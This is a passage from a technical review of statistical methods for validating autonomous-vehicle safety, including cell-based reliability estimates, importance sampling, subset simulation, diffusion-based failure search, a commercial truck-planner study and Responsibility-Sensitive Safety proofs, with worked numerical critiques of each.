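To measure λ_i, engineers need to know the correct label for every input in a cell. Zhao and colleagues rely on the observation that, in image collections, images with different correct labels are always at least some minimum distance apart. If the cells are small enough, one labelled image gives the correct label for its whole cell. If a cell contains images with different labels, they assume the network always fails there.

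Most cells contain no images. In these, the method takes random inputs, lets the network classify them, and treats the majority answer as correct. A network that was consistently wrong throughout such a cell would get a perfect score. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest having people label the inputs in badly failing regions, but someone would first have to find those regions.

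### Where cells run out

The method works in two dimensions. For points in a square, Zhao and colleagues used 250 × 250 cells and estimated a failure rate of about 0.5%. But a small MNIST image of a handwritten digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Even if each pixel had only two values, light and dark, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, or about 10²³⁶.

Zhao and colleagues therefore use a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image into a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. They compress the MNIST digits to 8 numbers and the small colour photographs in CIFAR10 to 16, and estimate the operating distribution in this smaller space. Dividing each of 16 dimensions into ten steps still produces 10¹⁶ cells. Evaluating one CIFAR10 cell took 6.74 seconds, so a single computer would need about two billion years to evaluate them all. Zhao and colleagues evaluated the 23,000 most probable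 cells, which takes about 43 hours at that speed.

They suggest evaluating enough cells to cover, say, 99% of the operating distribution and assuming that the network always fails in the rest. In the three-cell example, this means evaluating the first two cells and setting the failure rate of the third to 1, which gives a total of 0.0018 + 0.01 = 0.0118, more than twice the true value. With a 99% threshold, the result can never fall much below 1%, however good the network is. To support a claim of one failure in a million, the evaluated cells would have to cover at least 99.9999% of the distribution.

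Compression makes the operating distribution easier to estimate, but the number of cells that need testing stays the same because, as Zhao and colleagues note, robustness concerns the original pixels.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) develops the method further by drawing a limited number of cells at random from those around collected images. It weights each cell's failure rate by the cell's estimated probability. This has a flaw if the images were collected at their natural frequencies, as the method assumes, and each is equally likely to be drawn. Common conditions then count twice, because they supply more images and each image also gets a larger weight. In the three-cell example, the weighted average would approach

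$$\frac{0.9^2 \times 0.001 + 0.09^2 \times 0.01 + 0.01^2 \times 0.3}{0.9^2 + 0.09^2 + 0.01^2} \approx 0.0011$$

which is less than a quarter of the true failure rate of 0.0048. A plain average over the drawn images would avoid the error.

### Operating conditions from recorded data

All these methods need to know which inputs the system should be able to handle. Experts normally write the ODD by hand, but Christensen and colleagues derive it from recorded operating states. They surround each recorded state x_i with a bell-shaped function α_i, which equals 1 at that state and falls towards 0 with distance. The affinity of a new state x combines all these functions:

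$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

If two recorded states contribute 0.6 and 0.5, the affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A state belongs to the ODD if its affinity reaches a threshold. Christensen and colleagues set this threshold so that the ODD wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of normal operation, such as 10%. Engineers can also specify states that must stay outside the ODD, and the method narrows the nearby functions until those states are excluded.

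They tested this on the vertical and horizontal parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, for which they already knew the true ODD. For the vertical part, they used 622,110 recorded states. At the threshold for 10% exclusion, over 99% of the test states that the method accepted were inside the true ODD, but it recognised only 59% of the states inside it. For the horizontal part, it recognised 46%. Both figures were low because the recordings contained no states from large parts of the ODD.

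The method worked less well in an artificial case with five dimensions and sparse data. It ranked states fairly well by how likely they were to belong to the true region, but the boundary it derived depended heavily on the width of the bell-shaped functions. At a fixed threshold, the derived and true regions overlapped by at most 3% of their combined volume with the default width, and by up to 59% with a narrower one. The cut-in description has eighteen dimensions, so its boundary would probably be even harder to find.

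Christensen and colleagues stress that the derived region shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. If a fleet often drives too fast in fog, that behaviour becomes part of the ODD. The derived ODD may also omit a rare but legitimate condition, and tests that cover that ODD completely would then never include it.

### Performance by situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, keep the engineer's own categories and estimate how well a component performs in each. They divide the ODD into situations, such as rain at night, and count successes and failures separately. With r successes and s failures, the estimated success rate E and the remaining uncertainty u are

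$$E = \frac{r+1}{r+s+2} \qquad\qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

if the assessor starts with no preference either way. With no observations, E is 50% and u is 1. As observations accumulate, E approaches the observed success rate and u approaches 0.

Herd and colleagues applied this to YOLOv12, an object-detection network, trained and tested on driving images from the BDD100K collection. They counted how many of the people in the images the network detected.

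| Situation | Detected | Missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The overall rate does not show how poor the result was in fog. Although that result comes from only 22 people, chance alone is unlikely to explain it, because the formula's 95% interval runs from about 10% to 44%, well below the overall rate. However, the calculation treats the 22 people as independent, and several of them may have appeared in the same few images.

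The labels must also be correct. Suppose 1% of the people seen on clear days were mistakenly recorded under fog at dawn or dusk. The estimated detection rate for those foggy conditions would double to 51%, and its uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030, making the wrong estimate look better supported. Herd and colleagues report that such mistakes increase uncertainty, but under their formula it must decrease whenever a situation gains observations.

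Defining more situations would give a finer picture, but many of them would have no data, as with the recorded cut-ins, and their estimates would stay at 50%. Herd and colleagues expect this problem in any realistic ODD and suggest hierarchical descriptions, which would let related situations share evidence. They also warn that failures may cluster within a situation, for example among people in dark clothing at night, and that the analysis misses conditions nobody listed.

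### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an altered image that looks almost the same as the original and has the same correct label, but gets a different answer from the network. Nearness between images can therefore be a poor guide to the network's behaviour. The cell method relies on a minimum distance between differently labelled images, which ensures that the correct answer is constant within a cell, but the network's answer can still vary there.

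The number of dimensions helps explain why such small changes can matter. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it has d inputs, all with weights of +1 or −1, and each input changes by ε, up or down. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the sum grows by dε. If the signs are random, the sum typically changes by only √d × ε. For the 3.1 million numbers in the colour image, matching the signs to the weights therefore has about 1,800 times the effect of choosing them at random. Real networks are more complicated, but the example shows how an input can withstand many random changes and still be close to a dangerous one.

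Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence on random changes. They compared each network's error on ordinary test data with its failure rate inside the cells they evaluated:

| Data | Ordinary test error | Average failure rate over cells | Average weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 1.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| MNIST digits | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR10 photographs | 8.5% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

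For both image collections, the networks failed much more often within the cells than on the test images. The weighted figure for MNIST is closer to the test error, which suggests that the less probable cells caused most of the extra failures there. Some of the difference may come from the autoencoder, because the method tests images reconstructed from the compressed space, and these may look different from the photographs or digits the networks were trained on.

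The shorter descriptions offer little protection against adversarial examples. An autoencoder that reduces an image to 16 numbers discards most small pixel changes, so it can map an adversarial example to almost the same point as the original. In CUBICS, both images would count as the same weather and time of day. One successful test is therefore weak evidence about the other images in the same cell or situation.

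How much this affects the failure rate depends on how often harmful changes occur. If one in a million possible changes causes a failure and all are equally likely, ordinary traffic will rarely produce a harmful one, and a thousand random tests in the cell will find none 99.9% of the time. Someone who places stickers on a road sign can make such a change far more likely. So can dirt on a lens or low sun, because each changes many pixels together. Zhao and colleagues assume that all inputs within a cell are equally likely, but they note that real variations, such as in lighting, may be distributed differently and that a safety case would have to justify the assumption.

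## Third view: sample dangerous cases more often and correct for it

Measuring a failure rate of one in a million to within 10% takes 100 million random runs, and only about 100 of them end in failure. Testing for coverage doesn't direct the effort much better, because a condition that the car always handles gets as many tests as one in which it often crashes. On the third view, engineers should run dangerous scenarios far more often than they occur in traffic and then correct the result mathematically. This still gives the failure rate under the operating distribution, but with far fewer runs.

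### Weighting the results

Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x under the operating distribution P. Engineers draw their scenarios from another distribution, with probabilities q(x), that favours dangerous ones. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the failure rate unchanged:

$$\mu = \sum_x p(x)\,f(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x)$$

The right-hand side is an average over scenarios drawn from q, so n runs give the estimate

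$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,f(x_i) \qquad\text{with}\qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

This method is called importance sampling. The weight w is small for scenarios that the engineers run more often than they occur, and large for those they run less often. The estimate is correct on average as long as q(x) is above zero for every possible scenario in which the system can fail.

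The earlier car fails in one of every thousand cut-ins on snow and in no others, and 1% of cut-ins happen on snow, so its failure rate is 1 in 100,000. If engineers put snow in half of their runs, each snowy run has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. In 200,000 runs, they would see about 100 crashes, and the estimate would be 100 × 0.02 / 200,000, which is again 1 in 100,000. Random sampling would need about ten million runs to produce as many crashes.

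The relative error r of the estimate depends on the weights of the runs that fail:

$$r^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}_q[w^2 f]}{\mu^2} - 1\right)$$

The best choice is q(x) = p(x)f(x)/μ. Every run then fails and every weight equals μ, so a single run gives μ exactly. Building this distribution would require already knowing μ and every scenario in which the system fails, but practical methods try to approximate it.

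### How many variables ruin the weights

Suppose each scenario variable follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The engineers shift its mean by 0.5 towards danger. For one variable, the weight is

$$w(x) = \frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{e^{-(x-0.5)^2/2}} = e^{1/8 - x/2}$$

The average of w under q is 1, as it must be, and the average of w², its second moment, is e^(1/4), or about 1.28. The weights of independent variables multiply, so for d variables

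$$\mathbb{E}_q[w^2] = e^{d/4}$$

The second moment is 4.5 for six variables and 90 for eighteen. If the eighteen variables take new values at each of 50 time steps, there are 900 variables in total, and it rises to about 5 × 10⁹⁷.

Suppose a run fails only if one variable exceeds 4.75, which happens about once in a million runs. Shifting the mean of that variable alone to 4.75 makes half of the runs fail, and about 540 runs are enough for a relative error of 10%. If the engineers also shift the other seventeen variables by 0.5, they need about 45,000 runs. If they shift all the others over 50 time steps, they need about 10¹⁰⁰ runs. Random sampling would still need 100 million.

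The engineers might not notice the problem. With 900 shifted variables, a typical weight is about 10⁻⁴⁹. The average weight is 1 only because a few runs have enormous weights, and those runs are so improbable that no computer will ever draw one. Any estimate the engineers can compute is therefore far too low and makes the car look almost perfectly safe.

### Moving towards failure in stages

Engineers rarely know beforehand which variables to shift, or how far. Several methods estimate this in stages, using a graded measure of danger such as the shortest distance between the vehicles. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) lists adaptive importance sampling and subset sampling among the alternatives to random sampling for models that take a lot of computation to run.

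The cross-entropy method restricts q to a simple family, such as bell curves, and adjusts it step by step:

1. Draw scenarios from the current q, starting with p, and run them.
2. Select the most dangerous tenth, say, of the runs.
3. Fit a new bell curve to those runs, using the weights p/q.
4. Repeat until enough runs end in failure, then draw a final set and calculate the weighted estimate.

A single bell curve can't describe failures that lie in several separate places. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) tests a two-dimensional problem with three failure regions. As failures became rarer, a competing method with thin-tailed distributions missed the third region, which biased its estimate. The paper's method uses heavier-tailed distributions, which keep some probability far from the centre, and reaches the failure region in fewer iterations.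 *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found a similar problem in a driving simulation, where the cross-entropy method drew too few failures from two common groups and too many from a rare one.

Missing a region is dangerous because the estimate can look precise even when it is wrong. Suppose the car that fails on snow also fails in another situation that occurs in 1 in 100,000 cut-ins but only 1 in a billion runs under q. Its true failure rate is 2 in 100,000. A set of 200,000 runs under q will almost certainly miss the other situation and give an estimate of 1 in 100,000, with an apparent error of about 10%.

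One safeguard is to draw a tenth of the runs from P itself, which caps every weight at ten. But those 20,000 ordinary runs have only an 18% chance of including the missed situation.

Subset simulation avoids weights altogether. It divides a rare failure into a sequence of less rare events F₁, F₂ and so on, each contained in the one before, with failure as the last:

$$\mu = P(F_1)\,P(F_2\mid F_1)\cdots P(F_m\mid F_{m-1})$$

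F₁ might be a time to collision below four seconds, and F₂ a time below three. The method draws ordinary runs, chooses a threshold that a tenth of them fall below, and uses that tenth as starting points. It then makes small random changes to the scenarios, rejecting any change that takes a scenario back above the threshold. The rules for accepting the other changes preserve the relative probabilities of scenarios under P. The method repeats these steps with stricter thresholds until the runs reach failure.

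If the probability of passing each of six stages is one in ten, the overall rate is one in a million. With independent runs, estimating that rate to a relative error of 10% would take 5,400 runs per stage, or 32,400 in total. The real total is higher because each scenario resembles the one it came from. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) write in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* that methods that move through the space in this way perform poorly when there are many dimensions. These methods can also miss failures that don't begin as near misses, such as those caused by a sudden jump in a learned component's behaviour.

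*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines stages with a mixture of sampling distributions. It reports accurate estimates for failure probabilities between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁵, and the method's advantage over two related methods grew as failures became rarer and the number of dimensions increased. Even the smallest of these probabilities is about 8,000 times the chance of a fatal crash in a ten-second run at the rate for human drivers.

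### Changing traffic only at critical moments

In the 900-variable example, most of the damage came from shifting variables unrelated to the failure. Feng, Sun and colleagues avoid this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023) by letting the surrounding vehicles drive naturally except at a few critical moments, when one chosen vehicle may make a dangerous move, such as cutting in.

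Let s_k be the positions and speeds of all vehicles at time step k, and u_k the manoeuvres of the surrounding vehicles. The weight of a whole run is

$$w(x) = \prod_{k=0}^{T} \frac{P(u_k \mid s_k)}{q(u_k \mid s_k)}$$

Whenever traffic behaves naturally, the two probabilities are equal and the factor is 1, so only the critical moments affect the weight. If a driver would naturally cut in with probability 0.001 and the test raises this to 0.1, the factor is 0.01 when the driver cuts in and 1.11 when the driver doesn't. A run may have thousands of variables, but only a handful of the factors in its weight differ from 1.

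A criticality measure identifies these moments by putting a rough upper limit on the chance of a crash within, for instance, the next second. It also determines the vehicle and the dangerous move. A neural network learns how likely that move should be through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. Feng and colleagues derive the score from the variance of the estimate, so it penalises crashes that carry large weights.

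A run without a crash gets zero on this score, which is the best possible result. If the network gathers its own training data, it can therefore improve its score by avoiding crashes that are hard to evaluate, and the test then underestimates the crash rate. Feng and colleagues observed this in their experiments and solved it by collecting the training data with a fixed rule that makes the dangerous move 1% of the time.

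The method is called "dense" because it discards uncritical time steps from the training data, which counters the curse of rarity. In a separate experiment, the network controlled the eight vehicles nearest the automated car and was trained to make it crash. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress, but the dense version, which discarded 99.3% of the time steps, learned to cause crashes.

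### What the acceleration factors compare

Feng and colleagues built a traffic simulation from driving recorded around Ann Arbor, Michigan, and tested simulated automated cars in it. They counted the tests needed to bring the 90% confidence interval within 30% of the estimate, and compared that count with the number needed under random sampling in the same simulation.

| Test | Random tests needed | Tests with the method | Times fewer |
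|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, 2 lanes, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Highway, 3 lanes, 400 m | 100 million | 44,000 | 2,300 |
| Highway, 2 lanes, 4 km | 29 million | 13,000 | 2,200 |
| Highway, 3 lanes, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car, highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

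In the two-lane, 400-metre test, the car crashed about 20,000 times as often as under natural traffic, but the number of tests needed fell by a factor of only 2,100. The reduction was smaller because the faster method's crashes have unequal weights, so it needs about 290 crashes to reach the precision that random sampling reaches with about 30.

The factors don't include the simulations used to train the network. Those simulations matter less if engineers can reuse the network, and a second simulated car showed a similar gain without retraining.

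The track figures need more caution. A real Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware drove among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. Even 10,000 laps would have been too many for an academic group, so Feng and colleagues used a simplified traffic model for the track tests, and the factors above 100,000 apply to that model. The car also received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio, so the crash rate excludes any failure to detect another vehicle. The study as a whole mostly varies traffic and road layout rather than weather.

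Feng and colleagues call the estimate unbiased in the sense that it has the same average as random tests in their simulation, so it can be no more accurate than the simulated traffic. They compared it with 234 million random runs, and the results, including crash types and impact speeds, agreed within the precision of the tests.

### Correcting the estimate afterwards

A sampler also produces chance errors that engineers can remove. Suppose it should put snow in half of the runs but happens to do so in 52%. If failures occur only on snow, the estimate will tend to be 4% too high. Engineers can correct for the excess because they know the share should be 50%.

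This is the idea behind control variates. Engineers choose a quantity h(x) whose average θ they know and which tends to rise and fall with the weighted result. They then estimate

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[w(x_i)\,f(x_i) - h(x_i)\bigr] + \theta$$

Subtracting h removes the part of the noise that it shares with the result, and adding θ restores the correct average.

In *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022) apply this to tests that combine several samplers, each designed around a different simple model of the car. Combining samplers protects against any one model being wrong, but the poor samplers add noise. The researchers derive the control variates from how often each sampler would have chosen a given run, and use a regression on the finished test results to determine how much of each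 to subtract.

Using every time step of a scenario would create too many control variates. Yang and colleagues count 10¹⁰² combinations for ten samplers and a ten-second scenario at ten steps per second. They therefore use only the critical moments, as Feng and colleagues do, and group runs by the number of critical moments in each.

The test case is an overtaking scenario on a two-lane road. A car in the left lane may cut in front of the automated car in the right lane, and a full description takes more than 1,400 numbers. Random sampling needed about 120 million tests to reach 30% precision. Importance sampling reduced this to 8.71 million on average, and the correction reduced it further to 1.29 million, about 93 times fewer than random sampling. Across twelve versions of the automated car, the correction alone reduced the number of tests by a factor of about ten on average. All twelve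 used the same simple car-following formula with different settings, so these results provide little evidence about commercial driving systems.

The correction and the confidence interval can't reveal a missed failure region either, because both are calculated only from the runs engineers have. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes bounds that hold for a finite number of samples, whatever the shape of the distribution, and mentions Hoeffding's and Bennett's inequalities as examples.

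Such guarantees can require many runs. If no weight exceeds ten, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2 × 10¹⁶ runs to estimate a rate of one in a million to within 10% at 95% confidence. Bennett's inequality, which also uses the variance, requires far fewer.

### Finding failures without measuring a rate

Engineers who only want examples of failures to fix can drop the weights, which also avoids the problem of high dimensions described above. But without the weights, the search doesn't give a failure rate.

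In adaptive stress testing, a reinforcement-learning agent searches for failures by disturbing the simulation at every time step, for instance by adding errors to the sensor readings. The agent scores higher if the disturbances are likely and the run ends in a collision. Delecki and colleagues point out that such methods tend to settle on one kind of failure.

Their own method, diffusion-based failure sampling, aims for the whole range of failures. The target is the operating distribution restricted to failures:

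$$p^{*}(x) \propto f(x)\,p(x)$$

This is the ideal sampling distribution from above, except that the formula leaves out the constant 1/μ. The method learns to approximate the distribution without calculating that constant.

The method uses a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into a realistic sample in many small steps, as image generators do. Here the samples are sequences of disturbances. The method runs an initial set of random disturbances, measures how close each run came to failure, and trains the model on the results. It then uses the model to generate more dangerous disturbances, runs them, and retrains the model on those that came closest to failure. It repeats this cycle until the samples lead to failure.

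Delecki and colleagues tested the diffusion method on problems with between 2 and 1,200 variables and report that it found more varied failures in fewer runs than the cross-entropy method and adaptive stress testing did. One problem was a simulated moon lander with 400 variables, which missed its landing pad in about 1 in 1.8 million runs. Estimating that rate took two billion random simulations and 520 days of sampling time. The diffusion method was limited to 100,000 runs, in which random sampling would have had about a 5% chance of finding any failure.

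### Tests on a commercial truck planner

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applies both search methods to the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. Torc Robotics, which develops such trucks, supported the study, and some of its staff are co-authors.

In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position contains errors. At 50 metres, the lengthwise error has a standard deviation of 2 metres. Warner and colleagues chose this distribution as the largest error a sensor specification would allow and did not measure it on a real sensor.

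| Method | Runs | Share with a collision | Average log-likelihood | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

A much simpler planner crashed in 40.1% of random runs, so the commercial planner's lack of collisions shows that it is considerably better. But by the zero-failure bound, 2,000 runs without a collision establish only that it fails in less than about 0.15% of such runs, which isn't enough to show that it is safe.

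Adaptive stress testing found collisions with little computation, but nearly all of them followed one pattern, and they required improbable errors. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability density of the errors in a run, so values closer to zero mean more likely errors. If we compare the two average log-likelihoods directly, a typical error sequence from the diffusion method is about 10⁵⁹⁹ times as likely as one from stress testing. The true ratio is uncertain because each run's log-likelihood is summed only up to the collision, and longer runs usually have lower totals.

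Warner and colleagues also say that the diffusion method's failures were about as likely as ordinary random runs. That comparison is even weaker because a random run without a collision continues to the end of the simulation.

The diffusion method produced nine collisions. Warner and colleagues classify four of them as unavoidable, because at some point the truck would have had to brake harder than its limit of 7 metres per second squared. They attribute the other five to the planner. Ten more runs were near misses, with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds.

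"Unavoidable" may be too strong a word for the four collisions. The truck passed its braking limit on average only 0.23 seconds before impact. The collisions' average severity corresponds to a closing speed of about 10.7 metres per second, and at that speed a truck 1.5 seconds from a collision needs to brake at only 3.6 metres per second squared. Earlier braking might have prevented some of them, unless the other vehicle moved over too late.

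### Why 94.6% is not a failure rate

The 94.6% is the share of collisions among errors that an agent chose in order to cause collisions, rather than errors drawn from the operating distribution. Converting it into a failure rate requires weighting each collision by p(x)/q(x), and Warner and colleagues don't calculate these weights. If the collisions' average weight were one in a billion, they would contribute about one in a billion to the failure rate.

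The study's preliminary experiments show how much the collision percentage depends on the search. Before the main test, Warner and colleagues tried different training settings for the agent while keeping the truck's planner the same. With one learning rate, 3% of runs ended in a collision, and with a smaller batch size, 100% did.

Weights alone wouldn't be enough, because an agent that repeats one pattern provides no information about the others. The 3.1% from the diffusion method measures how often the model succeeds in producing a failure, not how often the truck fails, so a better model would have a higher percentage for the same truck. Even with correct weights and no missed patterns, the result would only be the failure rate in one cut-in scenario under the assumed sensor errors.

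### From failures to repairs

Engineers can use hundreds of collisions to guide repairs only if they can see what the collisions have in common. Warner and colleagues analysed 300 failures from adaptive stress testing with principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a dataset. Each failure is a list of position errors over time, and the patterns show which of these errors vary together. Clustering the patterns gave three groups. They converted each group back into a typical sequence of errors, which they call an "eigenfailure". Replaying these sequences caused collisions in every scenario they tried.

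The largest values in the patterns came just before impact, so engineers know which moments to examine. The sideways errors were similar in all the failures, while the lengthwise errors varied more. The first three patterns accounted for only 40% of the variation. Warner and colleagues conclude that lengthwise errors have more influence on the outcome. The opposite is also possible, since errors that vary widely among collisions may matter less. The analysis also covers only the failures that stress testing found, which were already unusually alike.

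Another approach is to search for the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions rather than for individual failures. Sharifi (2024), in *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, searches for the combinations of scenario and network output at which a driving system becomes unsafe. A wrong output isn't always dangerous. For example, the car still stops if its network mistakes an animal on the road for a pedestrian.

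The space of combinations is too large for an ordinary search, so Sharifi uses a cooperative evolutionary algorithm, which divides the problem into smaller ones and evaluates the partial solutions together. In a simulated driving case, this algorithm was more effective and efficient than a standard genetic algorithm, which searches the whole space at once. Sharifi describes the boundary in terms of probability because a simulated pedestrian may take a different path each time and a network may respond differently to similar inputs. Knowing the boundary helps engineers design a monitor that intervenes when a network's output would be dangerous in the current situation.

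Engineers can also train the car on the failures they find. The method in *Evaluation as Evolution* selects a few road users whose movements could change the outcome, steers them towards a collision while penalising unrealistic behaviour, and adds the resulting scenarios to the car's training. It found 9% more collisions than the best competing method on one driving dataset and up to 21% more on another, and retraining made the cars more robust. After retraining, engineers need new scenarios to measure the failure rate, because the car has already been trained on the old ones.

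## Fourth view: prove part of the space safe and bound the rest

Counting, covering and sampling all gather evidence one run at a time, and after a software update the earlier results may no longer hold. A mathematical proof can show, from a few stated assumptions, that no crash happens at any combination of speed and gap in a whole region, including the infinitely many combinations between the steps of a test grid. Engineers then have to test only what the proof leaves out.

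A partial proof can greatly reduce the number of test runs needed. Suppose a car fails in one of every million scenarios it meets on the road, and a proof shows that it is safe in 99% of them. All the failures then lie in the remaining 1%, where the failure rate is one in 10,000. Measuring the failure rate to within 10% takes a million random runs instead of 100 million, provided that engineers can sample the remaining scenarios in their natural proportions.

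### A safe following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that allow such a proof. All three work at Mobileye, which develops self-driving technology. They concede that no car can rule out every crash, because a car with traffic on all sides can't escape if a neighbouring car swerves into it. RSS therefore aims to guarantee that the automated car never causes a crash.

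The rules formalise five pieces of common sense: don't hit the car ahead, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on the right of way, take care where the view is limited, and avoid a crash whenever this is possible without causing another. The first becomes a minimum following distance. In the worst case, the car ahead brakes as hard as the assumptions allow, while the car behind speeds up during its response time ρ and only then brakes:

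$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}} \,\right]_+$$

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during the response time, b_min is the rear car's guaranteed braking, and b_max is the hardest braking assumed for the front car. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero.

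Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, so the values below are illustrative. Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 6 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. The safe distance is then 15 + 0.25 + 80.1 − 56.3, or about 39 metres.

If the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must brake at b_min or harder after its response time, until the gap is safe again. The proof is by induction. A crash can happen only after the gap has become unsafe, and the required braking is then enough to prevent one even in the worst case. Each dangerous episode therefore ends without a crash, and the next one starts from a safe gap. A similar formula covers sideways distance, and the proof extends to junctions and hidden road users. If everyone on the road follows all the rules, no collisions occur.

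RSS avoids the curse of dimensionality because a car can check each neighbour separately and then obey the strictest of the resulting limits on its acceleration. Ten neighbours need ten checks, whereas a table of every traffic state would be impractically large. With six numbers per car and ten values for each number, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues count 10⁶ᵏ states for k cars, which is 10⁶⁰ for ten. Separate checks work only because the rules never conflict. If a car also had to speed up whenever another approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

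### What the guarantee leaves out

The proof holds only while the assumptions do. If the car ahead has unusually good tyres and can brake at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the safe distance in the example rises to 50 metres, and a car following 39 metres behind may hit it. If the automated car's own tyres are worn and it can brake at only 5 instead of 6, it needs 55 metres. Engineers can make violations rarer by assuming that the car ahead can brake harder, but the automated car then keeps a longer distance. At the extreme, it has to treat every car in front as if it were standing still, which takes 95 metres here and makes normal traffic impossible.

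The guarantee also covers only crashes for which the automated car would be responsible, whereas the failure rate counts every crash. In the earlier example of a crash on snow, another car cut in 15 metres ahead of the automated car, travelling 8 metres per second slower. At 30 metres per second, RSS would require a gap of 65 metres even on a dry road, so under RSS the other driver is responsible. The automated car must still brake or swerve if that would help, but a crash would not contradict the proof. For such a scenario, f is 1 even though the car has obeyed every rule. This difference matters on real roads. In the insurance institute's study, automated vehicles had an advantage over human drivers that was much smaller for being struck from behind than for running into the car ahead.

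Some crashes have no clearly responsible party. Suppose the automated car follows at 39 metres and the car ahead swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle. The automated car needs about 90 metres to stop, so it will crash unless it can swerve too. Under RSS, the automated car may assume that the driver ahead was keeping a safe distance from whatever was in front. The driver ahead broke the rules but wasn't involved in the crash.

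*Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) defends this limit on the guarantee, arguing that avoiding every situation in which others could cause a collision is neither meaningful nor possible. It adds that Althoff and colleagues' method of calculating the areas other road users could reach makes a similar exclusion. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) calls it unrealistic to expect all drivers to always follow the RSS rules exactly, but finds the rules useful for deciding who was responsible for an accident.

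### Testing sensing and planning apart

RSS also assumes that the car correctly locates everything around it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore use a proof for planning and statistical tests for sensing.

Such a split can greatly shrink the space. If twelve of the eighteen cut-in parameters affected only sensing and the other six only planning, separate tests would have to cover 10¹² + 10⁶ combinations instead of 10¹⁸. Engineers can also test sensing on recordings, because the way a car drives has little effect on what its sensors record. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect that modifying the recordings can correct for the effect it does have. A planning update would then require no new sensing data.

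However, the sensing test has to measure the errors that affect planning. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 30 metres per second towards a stationary vehicle 150 metres ahead. If the vehicle is in the same lane, the car must start to brake at 3 metres per second squared. If it is on the roadside, the car needn't brake hard. A position error of 5 metres is only about 3% of the distance, but it can confuse these two cases and lead to the wrong decision. They therefore measure sideways position in lane widths.

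For safety, they count two kinds of sensing error. In a safety-critical miss, the system judges a dangerous situation to be safe. In a safety-critical ghost, it judges a safe situation to be dangerous, which can make the car brake hard in front of following traffic. They aim for one resulting accident per billion hours. Testing a single sensing system to that level would again take billions of hours, so they use several.

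### Redundant sensing

Suppose a camera subsystem and a radar subsystem each miss a danger once in 10⁴ cases. If their failures are independent, both miss it once in 10⁸ cases. But if 1% of each subsystem's failures are shared with the other, both miss it about once in 10⁶ cases, a hundred times as often.

With two subsystems, a car that brakes whenever either one reports danger has few misses but nearly twice as many ghosts. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use three subsystems and follow the majority, so that both kinds of error require two subsystems to fail together. If each subsystem has a probability of at most p for each kind of error, then

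$$P(\text{miss or ghost}) \le 6\,c\,p^2$$

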